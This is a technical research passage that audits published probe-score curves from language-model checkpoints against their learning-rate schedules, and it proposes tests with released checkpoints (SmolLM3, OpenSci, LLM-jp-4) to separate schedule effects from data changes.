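The same experimental design works for probe curves, with schedule-matched controls. Researchers can also train models on the same number of tokens at different learning rates. The results for cosine runs suggest that comparing finished runs may not be enough, because longer runs can include more training at low learning rates.

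The direction of the effect is less likely to carry over to probes. Quantization and added noise disturb the weights, so the rest of the network has to work with altered activations, whereas a refitted probe reads undisturbed ones. A sharper loss surface makes small changes to the weights more harmful, but it doesn't imply that the current activations carry less information about a word's part of speech.

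A larger principal angle does not imply a lower probe score, because a uniform rotation can make the angle as large as $\pi/2$ without affecting a refitted linear probe. The angles at SmolLM3's cooldown compare each checkpoint with its own fine-tuned version, not with earlier pretraining checkpoints. Neither Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues nor Rofin and colleagues measured decodability.

During SmolLM3's cooldown, the ordinary loss improved while the quantization error became much worse, so learning-rate decay could move a probe score in either direction. The size of the change is just as hard to predict, since with WSD schedules the quantization error rose with token count at 70 million parameters but not at 160 million.

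## Published rise-and-fall curves set against their schedules

Few published probe studies include a schedule-matched control, so a reader usually has only the plot, a list of training settings and perhaps the code. These can sometimes rule out learning-rate decay as the cause of the fall, but they can't confirm it, because in a decaying run the amount of training changes along with the rate. Still, comparing the curve with the schedule takes very little effort and helps identify which curves are worth testing in a controlled experiment.

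### How to audit a curve

Comparing a curve with its schedule starts with the step at which the score peaks, taken from unsmoothed data if possible. The highest of many noisy points is usually high partly by luck, so the last checkpoint tends to look worse than the best one even when nothing has changed. If 39 checkpoints all have the same true score, and independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best will be about 0.65 points above the average. A fall has to be clearly larger than this, or continue over many checkpoints, before it needs an explanation.

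A slow late decline is also easy to miss on a logarithmic axis. If the axis runs from 1,000 to 2 million steps, the second half of training takes up only 9% of the width.

Next, find the schedule. Papers often give the peak rate, the warmup and the number of steps but leave out the shape of the decay, which may then be in the training code or its default settings. Use the schedule's planned length $T$, even if training stopped earlier. It also matters where the code starts counting. In the original code for BERT, an influential language model that learns by filling in masked words, the rate after warmup is

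$$\eta_t = \eta_{\max}\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right),$$

with $t$ counted from the very first step and not from the end of the warmup.

The next step is to list everything else that changed between the peak and the end of the run, such as the mix of training text, the number of passes over it, the batch size or the sequence length. The list should also include interruptions, instabilities and any extra training the final model received.

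Last, compare the size of the fall with the size of the decay. If the score drops from $A_{\text{peak}}$ to $A_{\text{end}}$ while the learning rate, as a fraction of its maximum, drops from $r_{\text{peak}}$ to $r_{\text{end}}$, then

$$c = \frac{A_{\text{peak}}-A_{\text{end}}}{r_{\text{peak}}-r_{\text{end}}}$$

is the number of points that a full decay to zero would have to cost if it explained the whole fall. Roughly the same $c$ should fit each part of the decline. Under a WSD schedule, nearly all the fall should come during the cooldown, and under a cosine schedule it should be steepest around the middle of the run. If most of the fall happens while the rate drops by 2%, and the other 98% of the decay adds nothing, decay is a poor explanation. With linear decay, this comparison has almost no power, because a steady effect of training length gives the same straight line.

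The audit has three possible verdicts. Decay is excluded as the cause if the learning rate was constant or rising when the score fell, or if the score recovered during most of the decay. It is possible if the rate was falling over the same stretch as the score. The case is undeterminable if the published information doesn't settle which of these happened. These verdicts assume that decay pushes a given score in one direction throughout, so the test could miss an effect that changed sign midway.

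### Semantic roles in ALBERT

ALBERT is a compact variant of BERT whose layers all share one set of weights. Chiang and colleagues trained a version with 12 million parameters for 1 million steps, including 25,000 steps of warmup. They chose ALBERT partly because its small size made it practical to store 1,000 checkpoints. They then fitted linear probes to the activations of layer 8.

The scores for parts of speech and phrase types improved quickly over the first 100,000 steps, then fluctuated without further gain. The score for semantic roles peaked at around 150,000 steps and fell slightly over the rest of the run. Chiang and colleagues suggest that some of this information declined in particular layers while the network got better at its training task.

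They give the peak learning rate, about 0.00062, but not the shape of the decay. However, they used Google's official ALBERT code, and their settings look like its published training command adapted to a batch one-eighth the size, with eight times as many total and warmup steps and a peak rate lower by a factor of $\sqrt 8$. The command doesn't specify a decay shape, so they probably kept the default. That default was very likely a linear decay to zero, as in BERT's code, which ALBERT's code grew out of.

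On that schedule, the learning rate at step 150,000 was

$$1-\frac{150{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 85\%$$

of its nominal peak, or about 87% if the decay is counted from the end of the warmup. Most of the decay was still to come when the score began to slip.

One might conclude that decay had barely started and so can't be responsible. But a score peaks when the gains from learning become smaller than the losses from something else, and by 150,000 steps the gains may be tiny. Suppose that learning closes an initial gap of 50 points exponentially, with a time constant of 25,000 steps, while decay costs 5 points over the whole run:

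$$A(t) = A_0 - 50\,e^{-t/25{,}000} + 5\left(1-\frac{t}{1{,}000{,}000}\right).$$

The two slopes cancel at $t = 25{,}000 \ln 400$, or about 150,000 steps. The score then falls about 4 points by the end. These numbers are invented, and a 5-point loss from longer training would produce the same curve. But they show that an early peak is compatible with a slow decay that has hardly begun.

Chiang and colleagues mention no abrupt change during the ALBERT run, but the network trained on the same text many times, so repetition is a third possible cause of the rise and fall. The run took a million steps of 512 sequences each, which comes to about 260 billion tokens if most sequences were near the official command's limit of 512 tokens. The training corpus was 16 gigabytes, or roughly 4 billion tokens of English, so the network would have gone through it dozens of times.

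The decline is also small. The main plot averages three neighbouring points, which reduces noise but can shift the apparent peak by a checkpoint. Before the final version of the paper, Chiang and colleagues rewrote their probing code and got slightly different values with the same general trend. This makes a coding error less likely, but it doesn't show that a second training run would have the same decline.

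In the part-of-speech results, layers near the output at first scored lower than layers near the input, then overtook them, and declined after peaking. This would fit later layers gradually specialising in the training task, but either longer training or a falling learning rate could cause that specialisation. Learning-rate decay is therefore a possible cause of the semantic-role curve's shape.

### BERT and ELECTRA

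Chiang and colleagues also trained two larger models, BERT and ELECTRA (which learns to spot words that another network has replaced), and repeated the probing on them. In both, scores rose quickly and then levelled off or declined slightly.

The BERT run used the official code and settings, so the learning rate should have followed the linear schedule, which falls to 10% of its peak by step 900,000. Chiang and colleagues trained on sequences of up to 128 tokens until that step, then up to 512 tokens for the last 100,000 steps. Any change in the last tenth of the curve therefore coincides with both a very low rate and longer sequences. If they started the last phase as a separate job, the schedule may also have restarted.

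In ELECTRA, the scores of the layers near the output dropped noticeably, and Chiang and colleagues suggest that the training objective may be the reason. The objective could well explain which layers declined, but it stayed the same throughout the run, so it can't by itself explain when the decline began. Something that changed over the run, such as the amount of training or the learning rate, must also have been involved.

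### Probes that read all the layers

In two other studies of BERT-like models, linear probe scores did not generally fall. The probes in both studies used a learned weighted sum of all the layers as input, whereas the ALBERT probes used one layer at a time.

*Probing Across Time* trained its own RoBERTa for 1 million steps, or about three passes over 205 gigabytes of text, and probed 62 checkpoints for parts of speech, phrases, names and grammatical links between words. On average, 97% of the improvement came within the first 20% of training, and the scores then stayed stable. The main text doesn't give the learning-rate schedule. If it was linear to zero, as in BERT, about 80% of the decay happened after the scores had levelled off, with little visible harm to them.

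Some scores in the same study did fall, but they came from tests of the model's own answers, with no trained probe. In one test, the model has to choose between "not" and "really" to complete "It was ___ hot, it was really cold". Its score rose rapidly, fell for the rest of the first half of training, and rose again toward the end. After warmup, the usual schedules only lower the learning rate, so a steady effect of decay can't explain both turns, and neither can a steady effect of training length. The researchers conclude that the model doesn't store this knowledge stably.

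In another test, the model fills the blank in statements like "A chicken ___ has horns" with a word such as "never" or "always". It scored best at initialisation, and its score declined overall from there. Learning-rate decay can't have started this decline, because the learning rate had not yet begun to decay.

The plotted curves in this study are exponential averages with a coefficient of 0.5, so each point is the mean of the new score and the previous plotted value. This smoothing lags behind the data and can make a peak look later than it was. The researchers calculated learning speed from the raw scores, so the lag doesn't affect those figures.

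*Subspace Chronicles* probes five of the MultiBERTs, a set of BERT models that differ only in their random seeds, for nine tasks over 2 million training steps. Scores rose steeply between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and then slowly until the end. With BERT's linear schedule, the learning rate would still have been at 99.5% of its peak at step 10,000 and at 95% at step 100,000. Nearly all the decay would therefore have happened while scores were rising slowly.

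The study also measures codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels with the help of the probe:

$$L = -\,\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\beta}\Big[\sum_{x,y}\log_2 p_\theta(y\mid x)\Big] + \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\gamma).$$

The first term is the code length due to the probe's errors and uncertainty. The second is the length needed to describe the probe itself, given as the divergence between the distribution $\beta$ of its fitted weights and a simple prior $\gamma$. A shorter total code means the probe is simpler or more accurate. For parts of speech, the codelength kept shrinking after accuracy had levelled off, so the property was still becoming easier to read.

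The researchers also calculated the angle between the probes fitted at successive checkpoints. It was around 45° during the steep phase and between 5° and 20° by the end. They note that these changes do not strictly follow the learning rate, since some of the larger ones came when the rate was low. But 29 of the checkpoints fall in the first 20,000 steps and another 29 cover the remaining 2 million or so, which means the change per step fell far more than the angles did. Their observation is therefore weak evidence against an effect of the schedule.

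These flat and rising curves make it unlikely that decay lowers linear-probe scores in general, though gains from longer training could hide a loss from decay. Neither study includes semantic roles among its main tasks, so neither repeats the test on which ALBERT's score fell.

The choice of layers could also explain some of the difference. If a property moves out of layer 8, a probe fixed to that layer will show a fall, but a probe that reads all the layers can still detect the property. In the MultiBERTs, the most useful layers shifted during training, with topic information settling in lower layers and sentiment in higher ones.

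### The final layer of XLM-R

The evidence of such movement is clearer in XLM-R, a language model that covers 100 languages. In *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models*, Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022) retrained it for 1.5 million steps and saved 39 checkpoints. They fitted linear probes to the final layer to predict parts of speech, grammatical links between words, and whether one sentence follows from another.

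Most of the learning came early. For predicting which words are grammatically linked, every language reached 98% of its best score within 20,000 steps. Later in training, scores declined for many languages and tasks, even though the model kept improving at its training task in every language. Blevins and colleagues suspect that scores declined because the languages compete for the network's limited capacity. Which languages declined most varied from task to task.

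Each decline is the drop from a language's best checkpoint to the last one, so part of it will reflect luck in which of the 39 checkpoints scored highest. Each score is the average of five training runs of the probe, which reduces the noise from probe fitting but not the variation between checkpoints.

Probes of the other layers, on a smaller set of languages, showed that much of the information was still in the network. On average, the best internal layer beat the final layer by 7.59 points at naming the type of grammatical link, and by 2.93 points on sentence inference. To track the movement, Blevins and colleagues calculated an average layer weighted by probe score,

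$$\bar\ell = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, s_\ell}{\sum_\ell s_\ell},$$

where $s_\ell$ is the score at layer $\ell$. Over training, this average moved down the network by as much as 2.79 layers for grammatical links and 2.49 for inference. Lower layers often went on improving while the final layer got worse. The fall in the final layer is therefore at least partly a rearrangement, but this doesn't identify what caused it.

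For most training details, Blevins and colleagues refer readers to the original XLM-R paper. They kept its settings except for the batch size, which they cut from 8,192 to 1,024, and trained with the fairseq library. According to the documentation of Towhee, another machine-learning library, fairseq's polynomial decay is linear by default. If the XLM-R run used that default and ended at zero, the learning rate was at 93% of its peak at step 100,000 and 67% at step 500,000. But these percentages rest on a guess about a default setting, and the step at which the probe curves peak varies between languages and tasks.

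De Seyssel, Chi and colleagues, who later used the same checkpoints, left out the one at step 450,000 because a training instability had disturbed both its probe scores and their own measurements. They think gradient clipping probably caused the instability. A dip at that step would not be due to learning-rate decay or training length. Without a confirmed schedule, we can't tell whether decay explains the final layer's curve.

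### Language identity without a probe

de Seyssel, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminating Form and Meaning in Multilingual Models with Minimal-Pair ABX Tasks*, used these checkpoints to study how clearly XLM-R separates its languages. Their test needs no trained classifier. It takes three sentences, $A$, $B$ and $X$, where $A$ and $X$ are in the same language but have different meanings, and $B$ is a translation of $A$ into another language. The score for each triplet is

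$$\mathbf 1\big[d(X,A) < d(X,B)\big],$$

which is 1 if the activations for $X$ are closer to those for $A$, and 0 otherwise. Here $d$ is the cosine distance between activations averaged over each sentence. Chance is 50%. They tested 36 languages in 630 pairs, with about 100,000 triplets per pair, and averaged the results over the layers.

The abstract describes a decline in language discrimination over training. The results section describes the change in more detail, as a rapid decline early in training followed by a gradual recovery. Scores on a companion test for meaning, in which the model has to match translations, improved steadily.

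De Seyssel and colleagues give the final checkpoint as step 150,000, but the number is probably missing a zero, since the run lasted 1.5 million steps and they mention excluding a checkpoint from step 450,000. This needs correcting before an audit because, with linear decay, the learning rate would be at 90% of its peak at step 150,000 and at zero at step 1,500,000.

Learning-rate decay is a poor explanation for the early fall. Under any smooth schedule of this length, the learning rate had hardly dropped by then. If such a small drop had caused the score to fall rapidly, the rest of the decay should have caused a much larger fall, yet the score recovered. Decay could still be the cause only if an even stronger opposing effect began later.

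The schedule is a more plausible explanation for the recovery. If a high learning rate partly hid the differences between languages, discrimination would be worse near the peak rate and improve as the rate fell. But the network may instead have learned shared meanings first and finer differences between languages later, and the published scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

A low ABX score doesn't imply low decodability. ABX relies on the distance between sentences, which depends on all the directions in which their activations differ. If language identity occupies one small direction, unrelated differences between sentences can outweigh it, while a linear probe can read that direction and ignore the rest. Averaging over layers also hides some of the change, because language discrimination started high in most layers and later became concentrated in the lower layers and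 the output layer.

### Effective rank in OLMo 2 and Pythia

Some studies of checkpoints measure the overall geometry of the activations instead of a particular property. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) is the most comprehensive. At each checkpoint, they ran 15,000 passages of web text through the model and recorded the last layer's activation at the final token. They calculated the effective rank of these activations, which is high when they spread evenly over many directions. They used the same formula as Kulkarni and colleagues, except that each $p_k$ is a principal direction's share of the variance instead of a singular value's share of the sum of the singular values. Both versions give 2 for two equally strong directions. If the directions have 90% and 10% of the variance, this version gives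 1.38 and the earlier one gives 1.75, so the numbers in the two studies are not directly comparable.

Li and colleagues found that the effective rank went through three phases in OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and in Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. It dropped rapidly in what they call the warmup phase, grew by a factor of two or three in the entropy-seeking phase, and shrank again in the compression-seeking phase. Intermediate layers followed the same sequence.

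The phases coincided with changes in what the Pythia models could do. During the expansion, their predictions matched the frequencies of short phrases in the training text more and more closely, with the best match near the end of the phase. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, came during the later compression.

### Token frequencies or the schedule

The first phase coincides with the learning-rate warmup. Decay can't have caused that drop in effective rank, because the learning rate was rising. Either the warmup or the first stage of learning, which happens at the same time, might have caused it.

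Li and colleagues explain the phases by two features of language modelling. Some tokens are far more common than others, and the activations have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. To show that these features are enough, they analyse a small linear model. Let $F$ hold the features of each example and $W$ the output weights, and let $A$ be the predicted probabilities minus the correct answers. In continuous time, gradient descent gives

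$$\dot F = -\eta A W^\top, \qquad \dot W = -\eta F^\top A .$$

If $F^\top F$ and $WW^\top$ are equal at the start, they stay equal, and the two matrices have the same singular values. Each singular value $\varsigma_i$ then changes at a rate

$$|\dot\varsigma_i| = \eta\,|g_i|\,\varsigma_i ,$$

where $g_i$ measures how closely the current errors line up with that direction. Strong directions therefore grow fastest, and at the start the common tokens contribute most to $g_i$.

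The model first separates the common tokens. Its features then spread out as its predictions for those tokens become more confident, which raises the effective rank. By the time it learns the rare tokens, it has no unused dimensions left, so it encodes them mostly along directions that are already strong, and the effective rank falls. This final fall did not occur when all tokens were equally common, when there were enough dimensions, or when Li and colleagues replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with squared error.

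This shows that compression can happen without learning-rate decay. In fact, decay could not cause it in this model, as a change of variable makes clear. If $\eta$ varies over time, let $\tau = \int \eta\,dt$ be the learning rate summed so far. The equations become

$$\frac{dF}{d\tau} = -AW^\top, \qquad \frac{dW}{d\tau} = -F^\top A ,$$

and $\eta$ has disappeared. A different schedule makes the model go through the same phases faster or slower, but it can't add, remove or reverse one.

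The model can't rule out an effect of decay in real networks because it leaves out gradient noise and finite step sizes, which give the schedule its separate effect in the river-valley account. It does suggest a test. If token frequencies are the main cause, the phases of runs with different schedules should line up better when plotted against the summed learning rate than against the step count.

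In the real models, the compression happened while the learning rate was falling. Pythia used a cosine schedule. For OLMo 2, Li and colleagues list linear decay with a warmup, whereas Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues describe a long cosine decay followed by a short linear one. The learning rate falls after warmup in both descriptions, but an audit of the OLMo 2 curves would need to confirm which schedule was used from the developers' own records.

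Two observations make decay less likely as the main cause of the compression. In Kulkarni and colleagues' small models, those with fuller decay had a higher effective rank, not a lower one. Late in the training of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the effective rank appears to have expanded and contracted again, which a steady effect of a falling learning rate would not produce. Neither observation is conclusive, because the first compares only finished models and the second comes from a single run.

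Even a confirmed effect on effective rank would not establish an effect on decodability. If two directions each start with a variance of 1 and one shrinks to 0.11, the effective rank falls from 2 to 1.38, but a refitted linear probe without a penalty performs exactly as before.

An experiment by Li and colleagues shows how much information the weaker directions can carry. Pythia-1B correctly answered 83.8% of the questions in SciQ, a set of science questions with four options each. It still got 84.9% right when the researchers removed the ten strongest directions from its activations, but only 22.5%, about chance, when they kept only those ten.

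They also report that SciQ accuracy and effective rank were negatively correlated across checkpoints, with coefficients between −0.64 and −0.89 in the five larger Pythia models. But accuracy rose over most of training, so almost anything that changed steadily over the same checkpoints, including the learning rate, would correlate with it.

### Verdicts

The table shows whether learning-rate decay could have caused each fall. Decay is a possible cause for BERT and for the compression phase because the learning rate fell throughout the period after warmup, even though the exact peak is unknown.

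| Property and model | Peak | Schedule | Rate at peak | Other changes | Decay as cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic roles, ALBERT layer 8 | About step 150,000 of 1 million | Very likely linear to zero | About 85% | Repeated text | Possible |
| Four linguistic tasks, BERT | Early; slight decline at most | Linear to zero | Unknown | Longer sequences from step 900,000 | Possible |
| Four linguistic tasks, ELECTRA late layers | Not stated | Not stated | Unknown | None reported | Undeterminable |
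| Linguistic probes, RoBERTa | No general fall | Not stated | Not applicable | Three passes over the text | No fall to explain |
| "Not" or "really", RoBERTa (no probe) | First half, then a second rise | Not stated | Unknown | Three passes over the text | Undeterminable |
| "Always" or "never", RoBERTa (no probe) | Initialisation | Not stated | No decay yet | Three passes over the text | Excluded for the start of the fall |
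| Nine tasks, MultiBERTs | No general fall | Probably linear to zero | Not applicable | None reported | No fall to explain |
| Grammar and inference, XLM-R final layer | Varies by language and task | Possibly linear | Unknown | Instability at step 450,000; movement to lower layers | Undeterminable |
| Language identity, XLM-R (no probe) | Near the start, then a fall and recovery | Possibly linear | Near its maximum | Instability at step 450,000 | Excluded for the early fall, if the schedule was smooth |
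| Effective rank, first drop, OLMo 2 and Pythia | Start of training | Warmup | Rising | Rapid early learning | Excluded, though warmup is possible |
| Effective rank, later compression, OLMo 2 and Pythia | After the expansion phase | Cosine for Pythia; accounts differ for OLMo 2 | Unknown | Learning of rarer tokens | Possible |

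## Testing for a schedule effect with released checkpoints

Learning-rate decay may have caused the rise and fall in several published probe curves, but this can't be confirmed from the plots and training settings. A researcher can test for the effect without pretraining a model, because some developers release checkpoints from runs that keep the learning rate constant for a long phase. She can fit probes to those checkpoints and see whether the score changes when the learning rate starts to fall. The result would apply only to the model she tests, so it wouldn't explain what happened in ALBERT, but it would show whether decay can affect this kind of probe score.

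### Public runs worth testing

SmolLM3 is a good place to start. Hugging Face's model card for the intermediate weights, *SmolLM3 Checkpoints*, provides one checkpoint for every 40,000 steps (94.4 billion tokens), or 118 over the main training run. Hugging Face's announcement of the model, *SmolLM3* (2025), divides that run into three stages. The learning rate is constant in stages 1 and 2, which have 86 and 19 checkpoints, and decays linearly to zero in stage 3, which has 13. The drawback is that the mix of training text also changes when the decay begins at the start of stage 3.

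The OpenSci runs avoid this problem. *open-sci-ref-0.02* (Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues, 2025) released intermediate checkpoints for models with 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on a single named dataset. The learning rate follows a WSD schedule, with a cooldown over the last 20% of each run. In the 300-billion-token runs, the warmup takes 25,000 steps of about 4 million tokens each, so the rate is constant only from about 100 billion to 240 billion tokens. The 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 1 trillion tokens suit the test better because their rate is constant from about 100 billion to 800 billion tokens.

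The 8-billion-parameter LLM-jp-4 has three cooled branches on one trunk, all from before its developers changed the training text. The finished models and training configurations are public, but a researcher should confirm that the trunk and branch checkpoints are available to download before planning a study around them.

Apertus, trained on 15 trillion tokens, is another plausible candidate, since Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured quantization error along its training run. Anyone using it would first need to check the developers' records to find out when the learning rate starts to decay and whether the training data changes at that point.

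OLMo 2 is less suitable because it has no constant learning-rate phase to use as a baseline. But for every size except the smallest, the developers ran the short final decay several times with the high-quality data in different orders. The spread of probe scores across those runs would show how much results can vary between decays.

| Run | Schedule | Start of decay | Training text at that point | Checkpoints |
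|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, 3B | WSD | About 10 of 11.1 trillion tokens | Changes | 118, downloadable |
| OpenSci, up to 1.7B | WSD | 80% of the way through | Same dataset | Downloadable |
| LLM-jp-4, 8B | WSD with three early branches | About 0.2 trillion tokens before each branch ends | Same mix | Finished models public; branches unconfirmed |
| Apertus, 8B | WSD | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Studied by outside researchers |
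| OLMo 2, 1B to 32B | Cosine, then short linear decay | No constant phase | Changes at the linear decay | Studied by outside researchers |

### Benchmark scores in LLM-jp-4's branches

Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) show in *LLM-jp-4* how much a cooldown can change a curve. They ran cooldown branches that ended at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens, and evaluated the trunk and the branches on two sets of benchmarks. Scores rose steadily along the trunk and rapidly in each branch once the decay began.

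The trunk and the branches used the same mix of text, so new data can't explain these jumps. Training length can't explain them either, because each cooldown lasted only about 210 billion tokens and the trunk improved much more slowly. The scores jumped again when the final decay began much later, after about 10 trillion tokens, especially on tests of reasoning and school mathematics.

Plotting all these checkpoints by token count, without marking the cooled ones, would produce a curve that climbs steeply just before 2.1 trillion tokens and drops immediately afterwards, at the next trunk checkpoint. That drop would be a schedule artifact, since the trunk itself was improving.

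These benchmarks score the model's own answers, and probe results might change differently or not at all. The branches would still be a good schedule-matched control for probes, because the 8-billion-parameter model's three cooldowns all had the same length and shape.

### The onset test

Most public runs have only one cooldown. For these, a researcher can use probe scores from the constant-learning-rate phase to predict what later scores would have been without decay, then measure how far the actual scores differ from the prediction.

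She first fixes the probe's layer, way of combining tokens, labelled data, and procedure for standardising activations and tuning any penalty. These are best chosen on checkpoints from the constant phase, because settings chosen on the cooled model could favour it.

The next step is to probe many checkpoints from before and after decay begins. For SmolLM3, that could mean all 19 from stage 2 and all 13 from stage 3. Two or three on each side would be too few to distinguish a break in the curve from ordinary variation.

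She then fits a trend to the constant phase alone. If the scores there follow a straight line, with intercept $\hat\alpha$ and slope $\hat\beta$, the departure at a later step $t_j$ is

$$D_j = A_j - (\hat\alpha + \hat\beta\, t_j),$$

where $A_j$ is the measured score. Its standard error is

$$s\,\sqrt{1+\frac1n+\frac{(t_j-\bar t)^2}{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}} .$$

Here $n$ is the number of fitted checkpoints, $t_i$ are their steps, $\bar t$ is the average step, and $s$ measures how much the scores scatter around the line. The last term grows with distance from the fitted checkpoints because a small error in the slope causes a larger prediction error further away.

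Suppose the 19 scores from stage 2 scatter around the line by 0.3 points. At the usual 95% level, the first cooldown checkpoint would have to be about 0.7 points off the line to count as a departure, and the last one about 0.9. A decline of half a point at the end of the run would be too small to detect this way.

This calculation assumes a straight trend and independent errors. But a score that is levelling off will depart from any straight line, and scores at neighbouring checkpoints may drift up or down together. The researcher should repeat the procedure at a false onset, a step chosen from within the constant-learning-rate phase. If similar departures appear there, the departure at the real onset is little evidence of a schedule effect.

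SmolLM3's stage 1 is long enough to test many false onsets. A window of 32 checkpoints, 19 for the fit and 13 for the comparison, fits into the 86 checkpoints in 55 positions. But at most two of these windows can be fully separate, and the earliest ones include the rapid learning at the start of training. Shorter windows, with ten checkpoints for the fit and five for the comparison, would allow five separate trials, but the fitted trend would be noisier.

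If the score starts to fall well inside the constant phase, decay can't have started the fall. Decay could still steepen the fall later, and comparing the later scores with the earlier trend would show by how much.

A break that appears at the real onset of decay but not at the false onsets could be an effect of decay. In SmolLM3, the new training text could also explain it.

### When the data changes with the learning rate

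Hugging Face changed SmolLM3's data mix twice during training, and only the second change coincided with learning-rate decay. At 8 trillion tokens, while the learning rate was constant, it cut the share of web text from 85% to 75% and raised mathematics from 3% to 10% and code from 12% to 15%. At 10 trillion tokens, it cut web text to 63%, raised mathematics to 13% and code to 24%, and added datasets of instructions and worked reasoning.

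The change at 8 trillion tokens can therefore serve as a comparison in which only the data changed. If a probe score drops at both 8 and 10 trillion tokens, the change in data is a likely cause of at least part of the later drop. A drop only at 10 trillion is evidence for decay, but it isn't decisive, because the earlier change mostly added mathematics and the later one mostly added code. A property that depends on code or instructions might respond only to the later change.

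How quickly the probe curve falls also helps distinguish the two causes, because the data changed all at once while the learning rate fell gradually. If the decay covers the whole of stage 3, the learning rate is still at 92% of its peak at the first checkpoint after the change, when the model has already trained on more than 90 billion tokens of the new mix. If the curve has nearly finished falling by then, the data change is the more likely cause.

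That checkpoint, at step 4,240,000, may come from before the decay. According to Hugging Face's announcement, the decay takes up the last 10% of the steps, so it would start at step 4,248,000, whereas stage 3 starts at step 4,200,000. If both figures are exact, the model had by then trained on the new data at the full learning rate. The figures may be rounded, so it is worth checking the training configuration before relying on this.

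The OpenSci runs allow a cleaner comparison. Nezhurina and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model for both 300 billion and 1 trillion tokens on each of three datasets. Between 240 billion and 300 billion tokens, the shorter run is cooling down while the longer one is still at its constant rate. The effect of the cooldown on a probe score is then approximately

$$\big(A^{\text{short}}_{300}-A^{\text{short}}_{240}\big)-\big(A^{\text{long}}_{300}-A^{\text{long}}_{240}\big),$$

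where the subscripts are billions of tokens. If the score falls from 80% to 77% in the shorter run and from 80% to 79.5% in the longer one, the cooldown accounts for about 2.5 of the 3 points. This assumes that both runs used the same peak rate, which seems likely because Nezhurina and colleagues describe a single training procedure for the whole set. Random differences between the runs could also produce a small gap, so a consistent result on all three datasets would be much more convincing than a result on one.

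### Averaging weights in place of decay

SmolLM3 has no cooldown on its stage 2 data, but a researcher can approximate one by averaging the weights of several late trunk checkpoints, then fit a new probe to the averaged network. Averaging the checkpoints' probe scores instead would only smooth the curve.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, explain why averaging resembles decay. WSM stands for warmup-stable and merge, a schedule that keeps the learning rate constant and averages checkpoints at the end. Let $\theta_0$ be the oldest checkpoint in the average and $g_i$ the total update between checkpoints $i-1$ and $i$, with the learning rate included. Checkpoint $j$ is then

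$$\theta_j = \theta_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{j} g_i .$$

If checkpoint $j$ gets weight $c_j$ and the weights sum to 1, the average of $\theta_0,\dots,\theta_k$ is

$$\hat\theta = \theta_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,g_i , \qquad w_i=\sum_{j=i}^{k} c_j .$$

An early update is part of nearly every checkpoint in the average, so it counts almost fully, while the last update is part of only one and counts least. With five equally weighted checkpoints, the four updates between them count for 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, much like a linear decay. To imitate another decay shape, one first chooses the $w_i$, then sets $c_j = w_j - w_{j+1}$ for the checkpoints in between, with $c_k=w_k$ and $c_0=1-w_1$. A $1-\sqrt q$ shape over the same five checkpoints gives the oldest one about 45% of the total weight.

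The algebra is exact, but it only approximates a real cooldown. Tian and colleagues assume that the updates are independent and ignore the optimizer's internal state. In a real cooldown, each smaller step changes the point at which the model computes its next gradient, so the later updates would differ from the trunk's.

Even so, averaging can work very well. Tian and colleagues started from a language model with 16.3 billion parameters (1.4 billion active per token) that had trained on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant rate. They continued training it for 400 billion tokens on a high-quality dataset, once with decay and once at the constant rate with averaging. Across their benchmarks, the best averaged model scored 63.95 and the best decayed model 62.67. They chose the best checkpoint of each kind by its average on the same benchmarks, which may inflate both scores.

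Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues got a less favourable result when they applied LAWA (latest weight averaging), which averages the most recent checkpoints, to the constant-rate trunk of their 160-million-parameter model. The averaged models had lower loss than the trunk but higher loss than the cooled branches. After quantization to 3 bits, the averaged models matched or beat the cooled branches.

The two studies differ in model size, data and measure of performance, any of which could explain why averaging beat decay in one but not the other. The curvature that Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured matters more for probing. Averaging led to flatter regions of the loss surface than decay did. An averaged network and one trained with decay can therefore have similar loss but differ in other ways, possibly including what a probe can read.

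Tian and colleagues found that the length of training covered by the average affected performance more than the number of checkpoints or the spacing between them. The last 13 checkpoints of SmolLM3's stage 2 span about 1.1 trillion tokens, close to the length of its cooldown. These checkpoints are nearly four times as far apart as those Tian and colleagues usually averaged, so the researcher should check that the averaged network has a lower loss than the separate checkpoints. If it doesn't, it is a poor substitute for a cooled model. She should also compare its probe score with the trend at the middle of the window, because the midpoint of an equally weighted average is about 570 billion tokens behind the newest checkpoint.

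If the averaged network scores lower than that trend, the fall can happen without new data or a low learning rate. This suggests that real decay could also lower the score by reducing noise in a similar way, but averaging distant checkpoints may blur a feature that a real cooldown would preserve. If the averaged network shows no fall, decay could still be the cause, because averaging leaves out the many small updates of a real cooldown, and those updates may overwrite the property.

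### Changes that probe accuracy misses

A probe's accuracy can also stay level when decay begins, even as the representation changes. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* shows this problem early in the training of OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter model. The probe had to tell morally loaded sentences from neutral ones, for example "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". Its accuracy, averaged over the layers, was 94% at step 4,000 and 95% at step 36,000.

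The study then added random noise to the activations of the test sentences and rescored the same probe without refitting it. The noise had a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 or 10. The critical noise is the smallest $\sigma$ at which accuracy drops below 60%, or 10 if it never does. Over the same 32,000 steps, the average critical noise in the early layers fell from 10 to 1.8.

A probe can become more fragile in this way without making more errors on clean data. If an activation lies at distance $m$ on the correct side of the probe's boundary, noise pushes it across with probability

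$$\Phi(-m/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At a distance of $2\sigma$, the noise causes an error about 2% of the time. At a distance of $\sigma$, it does so about 16% of the time. Without noise, the probe is right in both cases.

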